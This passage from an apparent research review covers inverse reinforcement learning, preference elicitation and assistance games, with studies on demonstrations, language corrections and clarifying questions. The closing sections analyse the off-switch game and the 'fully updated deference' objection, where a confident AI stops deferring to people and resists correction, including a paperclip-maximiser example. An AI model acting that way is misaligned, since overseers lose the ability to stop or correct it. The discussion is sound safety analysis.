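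Doubling the number of demonstrations, n, roughly halves this bound, whereas halving the error in Abbeel and Ng's bound takes four times as many. The error in the estimated weights still shrinks only as 1/√n. But Villin and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, include a bonus for varied choices in the value, so the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. A small error in the weights then causes a loss proportional to the square of that error, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. With the bonus included, the demonstrator's own varied behaviour has no regret, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will outperform her.

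The guarantee extends to environments outside the set, but with an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This *irreducible bias* depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to directions in weight space that can't be learned from any environment in the set. It also grows with the square of the largest weights the system considers possible. If mud and sun shared a square in all ten gardens, the observer would never learn m − s, and a system sent to the garden with one muddy and one sunny route might still take the wrong one, however many walks the observer had watched. The remedy is to add a different environment to the set.

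### Five times fewer demonstrations

Villin and colleagues first ran tests on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, the system's choice among them made no difference. They then made sets in which the environments differed, either to a similar extent or very unevenly, with some similar to each other and others unlike the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the highest regret across 1,000 new environments. The table gives this regret multiplied by 100, and lower numbers are better.

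| How the system chose | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts, nearly all the improvement came from using several of them, and cycling through them worked almost as well as letting the system choose. Active choice helped most when the differences were uneven. In those sets, the system concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those where what it learned also applied to many others.

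The largest saving came in a set of 100 mazes. A system that chose actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the level that a system taking turns reached after 100. A system that first spent a third of the demonstrations on a warm-up improved later, and caught up only after about 60.

The theorem, however, covers only systems that warm up first. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the required warm-up length is conservative and that nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing the true reward. Their formula implies a warm-up of more than ten million rounds with the settings of these experiments. The theorem explains why choosing environments this way should work, but the savings at 20 or 100 demonstrations are an experimental result.

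Villin and colleagues also tested a system that picked all its environments before seeing any demonstration, as a team might have to if the expert were available for only one day. It did fairly well on the random environments, but on the mazes it did worse than alternating between choosing environments and seeing demonstrations. So much of the saving in the mazes came from using earlier demonstrations to choose the next maze.

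The active system often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. These mazes were informative in Villin and colleagues' simulations, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded them as useless. With no goal to reach, the simulated demonstrator wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that no open square was worth more than another. This conclusion depends on the model of the demonstrator. A person who found every goal walled off might give up or press against the wall nearest to a goal, and the system would then infer that she liked the spot where she stayed.

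### If β or the features are wrong

Villin and colleagues assume that the system knows the demonstrator's rationality coefficient β, but they also analyse what happens if the assumed value is slightly wrong. The error acts like a rescaling of the reward, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem. It adds an amount to the regret bound that more demonstrations do not remove. This amount grows with the square of the relative error, so going from a 10 percent error to a 20 percent error quadruples it. The result also covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, as long as one nearby reward function explains what she does in every environment, but not one whose mistakes change between environments.

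PAC-EIG has no such allowance for a wrong β, and active choice can make the error harder to correct. In the earlier example, a system assumes a β of 5 when the woman's is 1, and it assigns almost all the probability to the wrong goal after she goes right once by mistake. If it can choose where she starts, it will calculate that another walk from that square would add almost no information, and it will choose other squares instead. A passive observer with the same wrong β would probably see her start from there again, and two walks to the left would be enough to reverse the conclusion. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a system that samples reward functions can infer β along with the reward instead of assuming a value.

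The methods also differ in what they assume about features. Kleine Buening and colleagues attach rewards to states, so their method can't represent a dislike of particular actions. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, each state-action pair had its own feature, but their theorem allows any known list of features. The identifiable subspace contains only combinations of features on that list. If the woman minds the sun but the list includes only mud, the first garden appears to identify all her preferences, so the system has no reason to ask for a garden where mud and sun are in different places.

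## Studies with human demonstrators

Most simulated demonstrators follow the model that the system assumes, apart from noise that researchers add. Real people decide for themselves what to show, make mistakes, and sometimes misunderstand a robot's requests. Most studies with people have only about a dozen participants, but some of their results differ from what simulations suggested.

### Eleven people and three stopping rules

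Trinh and colleagues tried their value-at-risk test on 11 people recruited at a university. Each participant taught a simulated agent in six rounds, one for each combination of two environments and three stopping rules. In the grid environment, participants had to guide the agent to the goal quickly while avoiding squares with low rewards. In the driving environment, they wrote their own reward function by weighting three lanes, collisions and patches of dirt. Someone who wanted to keep right and avoid accidents might choose 1, 2 and 3 for the lanes, −10 for a collision and −5 for dirt.

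Each demonstration was one action in one situation. Participants kept adding demonstrations until the agent signalled that it had enough. They then viewed the policy it had learned and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intentions, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. The value-at-risk test used a regret limit of 30 percent at 95 percent confidence. The convergence rule stopped after three demonstrations without a change of policy, and the held-out rule set aside every fifth demonstration.

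| | Value-at-risk test | Convergence rule | Held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The value-at-risk test needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both environments. In simulations of the same two environments, the convergence rule needed slightly fewer than the value-at-risk test, but with people it needed two to three times as many. Trinh and colleagues don't explain this reversal. People's demonstrations may have been informative enough to keep changing the policy, which restarts the convergence rule's count.

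The differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Trinh and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the five-point scale in different ways, but the sample was also very small. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, comparing two sets of eleven ratings has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 points. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points, the gap between the value-at-risk test and the held-out rule in the grid, would take about 175 ratings of each. Each participant also rated all three rules, but the statistical test treated the ratings as if they came from different people, which can hide real differences.

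The study therefore gives good evidence that the value-at-risk test saves effort, but weaker evidence that it stops at the right time. The researchers knew the reward functions, so they could have checked how often actual regret was below 30 percent when the agent stopped, but they reported ratings instead. Eleven people would be too few to confirm a 95 percent success rate. Even if all eleven sessions in an environment had ended with low regret, the true failure rate could be as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent at the same confidence would take 59 sessions without a failure.

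### Do people choose good examples?

At the same regret limit, the value-at-risk test needed over 60 percent fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated demonstrators. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative starting situations, whereas the simulated demonstrators started from random ones. In the garden, a woman who wants to show how she feels about mud would start from the middle of the bottom row, not from the square next to the gate.

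The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing situations that participants chose with situations that a computer picked at random for the same participants and goals. The saving could also come from other differences between the study and the simulations, such as easier reward functions.

On average, 14 percent of people's demonstrations in the grid and 8 percent in driving were suboptimal, even though they had written the driving reward functions themselves. The value-at-risk test had tolerated more noise than this in simulation, but habitual mistakes would be more harmful than scattered ones, and Trinh and colleagues don't report which kind people made.

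Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, are less confident about people's teaching, noting that members of the public don't necessarily know which demonstrations are useful to a machine or when it has learned enough. In their study, 34 people, 29 of them with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a program to drive in a racing game. The program learned a policy directly, without inferring a reward. Participants could choose where the car started and had to decide when to stop teaching. Those who could give instructions in words as well as demonstrations produced more robust policies than those who gave demonstrations to a standard neural network.

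Zhu and colleagues excluded one other participant as an outlier. That person's trained car had an average speed of 7.3, slightly worse than the 7.7 of a car that only steered left. The exclusion makes sense when comparing averages, but an automatic stopping test is most valuable in cases like this, because the person would otherwise finish teaching with a policy that barely works.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

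People may also fail to show something they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes her laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the distance or was too busy to control it.

Merker and colleagues represent this with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. The probability of a path is proportional to

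exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …),

where φ₁ is the total of the first feature along the path, θ₁ is how much the person cares about it, and β₁ is how reliably she attends to it. Only the product of β and θ affects her behaviour. If she cares about the laptop (θ = 2) but isn't attending to it (β = 0), the product is 0, just as it is if she is attentive (β = 1) but doesn't care (θ = 0). More demonstrations given in the same way can't separate these explanations.

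Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, first uses a language model to remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider relevant, such as the distance to a fork. It then looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt hardly changes but its distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 50 centimetres, the person was probably controlling only the tilt. To judge how much variation is normal, the system simulates demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it, then finds which combination of neglected features best fits the real demonstrations.

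The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it infers the reward, it assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

The researchers first tested the whole method on simulated people, who gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more. The system generally recovered the reward faster than one that asked about random features, and performed almost as well as one that knew which features the person had ignored.

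The researchers then had 12 people physically guide a real robot arm. They told participants that it mattered to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. In each of three conditions, participants demonstrated two tasks three times each. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was unsure about. In the last condition it always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the system can detect what real people leave out.

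The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the paths chosen with the inferred reward. A change of 1 would equal the difference in quality between the worst and best available paths.

| Request to the participant | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot showed its own path first | −0.016 |
| Robot named the feature, and the system adjusted β | +0.021 |
| Robot named the feature, but the system treated all demonstrations alike | −0.017 |

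Naming the feature helped only when the system also used its knowledge of what the person was attending to. When the researchers applied the same adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So the study shows that knowing what a demonstration is about can make it more useful, but not that naming a feature leads people to give better demonstrations. The average improvement was only about 2 percent of the range. Without guidance, three more demonstrations made the result slightly worse, so extra data can do harm when the system misjudges what people were attending to.

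Participants also understood the request in two ways. When the robot said it was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some showed it how to work safely near the laptop, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. Participants therefore differed more from each other on the named feature than in the other conditions. They reported about the same workload in all conditions. Five preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its path, and two preferred no guidance. Several of those who liked seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to correct, but after watching it, participants often misjudged which feature the robot had neglected.

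### Using language to rule out details

People can also use words to tell a robot what to ignore. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies an arm that hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The system describes each moment with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the hand and the laptop. With few demonstrations, it can easily find a reward function that fits them by accident, perhaps because the arm happened to curve away from the laptop whenever it stayed close to the table.

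In Masked IRL, a language model reads the person's instruction and marks which of the numbers are relevant. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant ones and penalises any reward function whose output changes as a result. It minimises

fit to the demonstrations + λ × sensitivity to irrelevant details,

where the first term is lower for a better fit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system could instead delete the irrelevant numbers, but then it couldn't recover if the language model marked something important as irrelevant. In the experiments, deletion worked well when the markings were perfect and poorly when they came from the language model.

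When an instruction such as "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same points. If the arm detoured around the laptop, the model might expand the instruction to "Stay away from the laptop."

Hwang and colleagues report that a standard method of combining language with demonstrations needed on average 4.7 times as much data as theirs to perform equally well. This result came entirely from simulated people. Each person's goal was a combination of five features to seek, avoid or ignore, and a program produced the demonstrations and instructions. Shipps (2026), in the MIT article *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, presents the saving as relief for people who find it laborious to show and explain tasks, but the experiments didn't measure how much work anyone was spared.

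The tests with vague instructions were also simulated. Over five attempts at six simple goals, the language model found the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time. The researchers then used the most accurate of the five attempts to train the reward model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. Clarifying the instructions raised the share of marked details that were relevant from 53 to 71 percent. The model marked 91 percent of the relevant details before clarification and 88 percent after, a difference within the margin of error. Missing a relevant detail is the more dangerous mistake, because the system then learns to ignore something that matters.

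Real people took part only in the final test, where two experts guided a physical arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 assigned preferences. Reward functions trained in simulation still worked on these demonstrations. When the system used them to choose a path, its regret was lower than the standard method's, by 45 percent with markings from the language model and by 59 percent with perfect markings. This is good evidence that the method works on real movements. But experts who follow assigned preferences are unlikely to leave things out or change their minds, as an ordinary user might.

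### Correcting a robot in words

FLEX, a system from researchers at MIT and New York University, relies on language even more. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes how FLEX uses corrections to edit the robot's list of features, then uses demonstrations to work out how much each feature matters. If a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the laptop to the list, broaden that entry to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant bowl.

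In simulated grid tasks that required different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections, while the other methods added irrelevant features and got worse with more corrections.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm. Each made three series of five corrections, one with FLEX, one with the add-only method, and one with a method that starts with a long list of features and removes some. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent. They also rated it significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance and for avoiding unwanted side effects. Differences in ease of use were not significant.

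Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only described in words what was wrong with its current one. Experts provided the demonstrations separately on a real arm. When the researchers combined the descriptions with the demonstrations, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the five corrections. The study therefore shows that FLEX can learn from people's own wording, but not that they could teach it a task with a few corrections and no expert help.

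FLEX also depends on the user wanting what most people want. In Chu (2026), *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, the researcher Nathan Dennler explains that language models are trained on many accounts of liquids ruining phones and computers. Knowledge from these accounts replaces demonstrations the user would otherwise have to give. The researchers say that FLEX's reliance on common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

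### Ten labels and thousands of videos

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOTP, a method that infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Such methods often need hundreds or thousands of choices, but VOTP starts with about ten and uses them to label thousands of other pairs automatically.

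It does this by measuring how similar the clips are, using a model trained on videos of everyday human activities. Suppose a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2, and the system then compares two new clips, X and Y. It divides a total weight of 1 among the possible matches so that similar clips get more. If X matches clip 1 with a weight of 0.4 and clip 2 with 0.1, and Y does the opposite, the evidence that the person would prefer X is

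0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Perfect matches would give the maximum of 0.25, so the score is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The system keeps the new label if the score exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.15 and 0.45 in the simulated experiments.

With ten labels, VOTP averaged 92.8 on four simulated walking and hopping datasets, compared with 93.6 for a system that knew the true reward and 65.3 for one that used only the ten labels. On four simulated arm tasks, their success rates were 67.6, 71.0 and 31.0 percent, respectively. A program that knew the true reward supplied the ten labels for seven of these eight datasets. Luu and colleagues used human labels for the other, a hopping dataset where the program's labels had been ineffective for every method, even in large numbers. VOTP scored 91.1 on that dataset, compared with 36.5 for the system that used only the ten labels.

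Another test used a real arm, with a person choosing between clips. After five choices, the arm lifted a banana in eight out of ten attempts, compared with five for the system that used only the labels. After ten choices, it opened a drawer in seven out of ten attempts, again compared with five. These differences are too small to rule out luck. With ten attempts each, two equally good systems would differ by three or more successes about 35 percent of the time.

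KAIST's press release *Age of Robots Making Human-Like Judgments* (2026) describes learning human judgment from just a few videos. The method used only ten human choices, but for each task the real arm also needed at least 40 recordings of a person operating it and thousands of unlabelled pairs of clips. The method labels these pairs automatically by assuming that people like similar-looking clips about equally, so the labels add no new evidence about what the person wants. If the ten human choices don't separate two possible goals, labelling thousands more pairs this way can't reliably tell them apart.

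### Testing goals that researchers assigned

In most of these studies, researchers told participants what to want. This lets them compare the inferred reward with a known answer and count errors, but it also removes much of the difficulty of inferring a person's own goal. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people made six choices per task between pairs of robot paths, and the researchers compared the inferred rewards with the assigned ones. They suggest that a few outliers came from participants who didn't follow the instructions. That is a reasonable explanation in a study, but in someone's home an odd choice might be the only sign that the person wants something unusual.

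Ratings have a different weakness, because people can only judge the behaviour they see. The FLEX simulations include an example. A phone lies against a laptop, and the robot, which has learned to avoid only laptops, steers clear of both. A user watching would be satisfied, but if someone takes the laptop away, the robot may pass close to the phone. This is the same ambiguity as the one between mud and sun in the first garden.

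Small studies also provide little evidence about rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot does serious harm in fewer than one session in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 sessions without such a failure. These experiments did not put participants in situations where a mistake could have serious consequences for them. For safety, the FLEX participants watched a simulated arm, because some of the competing methods made the real one move erratically.

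A stronger test would let people teach their own goals, then change the scene and ask them to judge what the robot does next. The FLEX study came close by moving, adding and removing objects between corrections, but it assigned the goals and limited the changes to familiar objects on a table.

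## Experiments with assistants that act before they are sure of the goal

In most of the studies so far, a system first collects demonstrations and then acts on the reward it has inferred. An assistant that works alongside a person can instead choose at every step whether to do something useful, wait and watch, or ask a question, depending on how sure it is by then. Some actions need much less evidence than others, so there is no single moment when the evidence becomes sufficient. For example, a builder's helper can dig a house's foundations before learning what colour the door should be.

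### A game with one shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this arrangement its standard mathematical form, the *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing what the person wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values and learns more from her actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises expected total reward.

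The robot's reward is the person's own reward, so it has a reason to satisfy her desires without adopting them. If her behaviour shows that she wants coffee, the robot has a reason to bring her some, but not to want coffee itself. The robot also has a reason to learn what she wants, and the person has a reason to teach it, although neither is an explicit aim.

Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. Only θ is private in this game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see θ. The robot can act optimally using only the current situation and its posterior over θ. For most realistic tasks, the planning problem is still far too large to solve exactly.

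### Why a good teacher may act suboptimally

Ordinary IRL assumes that a demonstrator acts as she would if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way isn't always in her interest. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

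Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. If she does that, a robot that expects such an expert concludes that θ is below 0.5. It plans for the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

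If the robot allows for this, then under the best pair of policies she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that treated this choice as expert behaviour would misjudge her slightly but still make the right batch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watched a demonstrator move around a grid and then took over from a random square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than expert ones, whether the reward had three features or ten. The experiment shows how much teaching could help, but it didn't test whether people teach this way, because the instructive demonstrator was a program that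 knew how the robot would interpret its moves.

### Reading a person who teaches

If people do teach, a robot could learn more by expecting them to. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

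Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 20 percent, but she wants the wide shape, so she places her block at the side. A *literal* robot assumes that she is simply building, in which case she would place the block at the side every time for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. The probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33 percent. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top.

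She can't prevent this, because placing her own block on top would be a mistake and would also suggest to the robot that she wants the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that she is in this position whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, however rational the robot believes her to be.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that she chose her block partly for what it would tell the robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have removed all doubt by placing her block on top. She didn't, so the robot infers that she wants the wide shape. If she is perfectly reliable, one block makes the robot certain, whatever its nonzero prior. The effect is smaller if she is less reliable. By Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas, the probability that she wants the wide shape rises from 20 to 95 percent if her rationality coefficient is 10, but only to 31 percent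 if it is 1. Both figures assume a coefficient of 1 for the literal robot she imagines she is teaching.

They prove that this reasoning solves the whole game in one step if every goal has actions that indicate only that goal, and the person loses no reward by using them. Their algorithm checks both conditions about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal. The office supplies example fails the second condition because, at θ = 0.49, the informative choice reduces her reward by 0.02.

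The robot may also be wrong to assume that she is teaching. Other researchers had raised this concern, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot at least responds to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. The block example illustrates a possible drawback of that control. The table gives the share of cases in which the team builds the wrong shape, assuming people want the wide one 20 percent of the time and never make mistakes.

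| | She just builds | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 40% | 0% |

The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, while the pragmatic robot never fails people who teach. But when people build without trying to teach, half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the pragmatic robot misreads the goal of everyone in that half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated their method by calculation, so it is still unknown how often real people teach this way.

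### Building a house in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a Minecraft-based assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

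Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant alongside a simulated person using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the person did, so it was hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more useful, but they warn that this change could be dangerous because the assistant might then get more reward by stopping the person from building.

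The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This kind of search requires knowing the result and value of each move, but here both depend on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict, from everything that has happened so far, which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of each action. The same network also learns to suggest actions and estimate future reward.

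Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 building sessions with plans that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant got the same results when it acted on the network's suggestions without any search, so its advantage came from what it had learned, not from extra computation during the session.

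An assistant trained with a simulated person is useful only if real people behave similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared their behaviour with that of eight models. Two models built houses near-optimally, one of them approximating a Boltzmann-rational builder. Both predicted people's actions poorly and worked much too fast, completing about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors added up. The best predictor among them finished only 41 percent in ten minutes, while people finished 80 percent. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted actions almost as well as the imitation models and finished 75 percent in ten minutes.

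The experiment with this simulated person compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict the person's next action and took that action for them when it was confident. The other started from the same model, then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The simulated person needed 245 building actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

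Real players then built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When players removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan and removed others like them, which impressed the players.

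These results show that an assistant can be useful while it is still unsure about most of a very complicated goal. But guessing carried little risk in this task, because the penalty for a wrong block was 1 and anyone could remove it. The researchers also gave players their plans, drawn from the same collection of houses as the training plans, so the study didn't test what happens when someone wants something the assistant has never considered.

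### When a question is worth asking

When mistakes are harder to undo, asking first may be better than guessing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for a language-model assistant to decide whether to ask. It relies on the *value of information*, which is how much better the assistant can expect to do after hearing the answer.

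Suppose the robot is choosing a route through the first garden, and there is a 90 percent chance that the woman doesn't mind mud and a 10 percent chance that mud carries a penalty of 100. The muddy route has an expected value of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−93) = −3, and the dry route is worth 5 either way, so without asking, the robot should take the dry route. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can take the muddy route when she doesn't mind mud and the dry route when she does, for an expected value of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8. Asking therefore adds 1.8 to the expected value, and is worthwhile if the question inconveniences her by less than that.

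If she can correct the robot, asking may no longer be the best choice. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5, and calling the robot back before it reaches the mud lowers it by 3. Asking first is worth 6.3. Setting off towards the mud is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 6.5, because she calls the robot back only when she needs to.

REVOIR applies the same comparison to conversations in ordinary language. A language model generates several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, the system simulates the answers that users with these goals would give, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing an answer. It asks the question only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting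 now, which includes the benefit of any later correction.

In the simple user model, the user makes a request, answers every question, and in some versions can correct the assistant after it acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one language model prompt for this user inside REVOIR and a different one for the actual user in the tests, so the assistant's model of the user was not exactly right.

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 ambiguous questions. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR answered more accurately than general-purpose reasoning agents, which rarely asked questions. Two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, one of them slightly more so, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR was the most accurate method. In tests with a smaller model,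 it was also the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were allowed.

Higher reasoning-effort settings did not lead the general-purpose agents to ask for more clarifications. They asked for very few, and their accuracy improved little and unevenly. They apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whichever question they assumed the user meant.

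The second benchmark, ADAPT, simulates household tasks such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk but has not said so. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 percent of new users' preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, the share rose to 56.0 percent. An assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions reached about 44 percent and asked five times as many questions. REVOIR reached 58.8 percent for users whose preferences were among the examples, but performance on new users is the fairer test.

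Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had human annotators check the simulated user in the first benchmark, and the annotators agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. No real users took part in the main tests, and real people may ignore a question or give an answer that doesn't settle it. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early, as in the hay fever example. If none of its hypotheses mentions a nut allergy, it assigns no value to finding out about one.

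### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

A machine can also learn what a person wants from whether she stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to argue that a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. In the game, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means it announces its plan and lets the person decide whether to stop it.

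Suppose an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. She judges the action correctly 95 percent of the time, so if the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3.

The robot defers to the human because her decision depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well without waiting, by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

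Suppose the robot has learned more and is now 99 percent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so the robot prefers to act without her. If it deferred, she would block most bad actions, but these are now rare, and she would still block one good action in twenty. The two options are equally good when the robot is 97.4 percent sure. This threshold rises with the harm a bad action would do. If a bad action were worth −2,000, the robot would defer until it was 99.97 percent sure.

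Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain and the person can make mistakes, that guarantee disappears. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, they express the advantage of deferring as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction).

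Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of its belief. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks, the first term disappears and only the possibility of a mistaken correction remains.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in a more formal version of the game, where deference depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the person's judgement.

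### A machine that thinks it knows enough

A robot that is 99 percent sure of its goal may have learned from a wrong model. The objection known as *fully updated deference* is that once a machine believes it has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to let them correct it, even if it is mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, responding to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. Such an AI has a reason to let people correct it about the colour but not about the paperclips.

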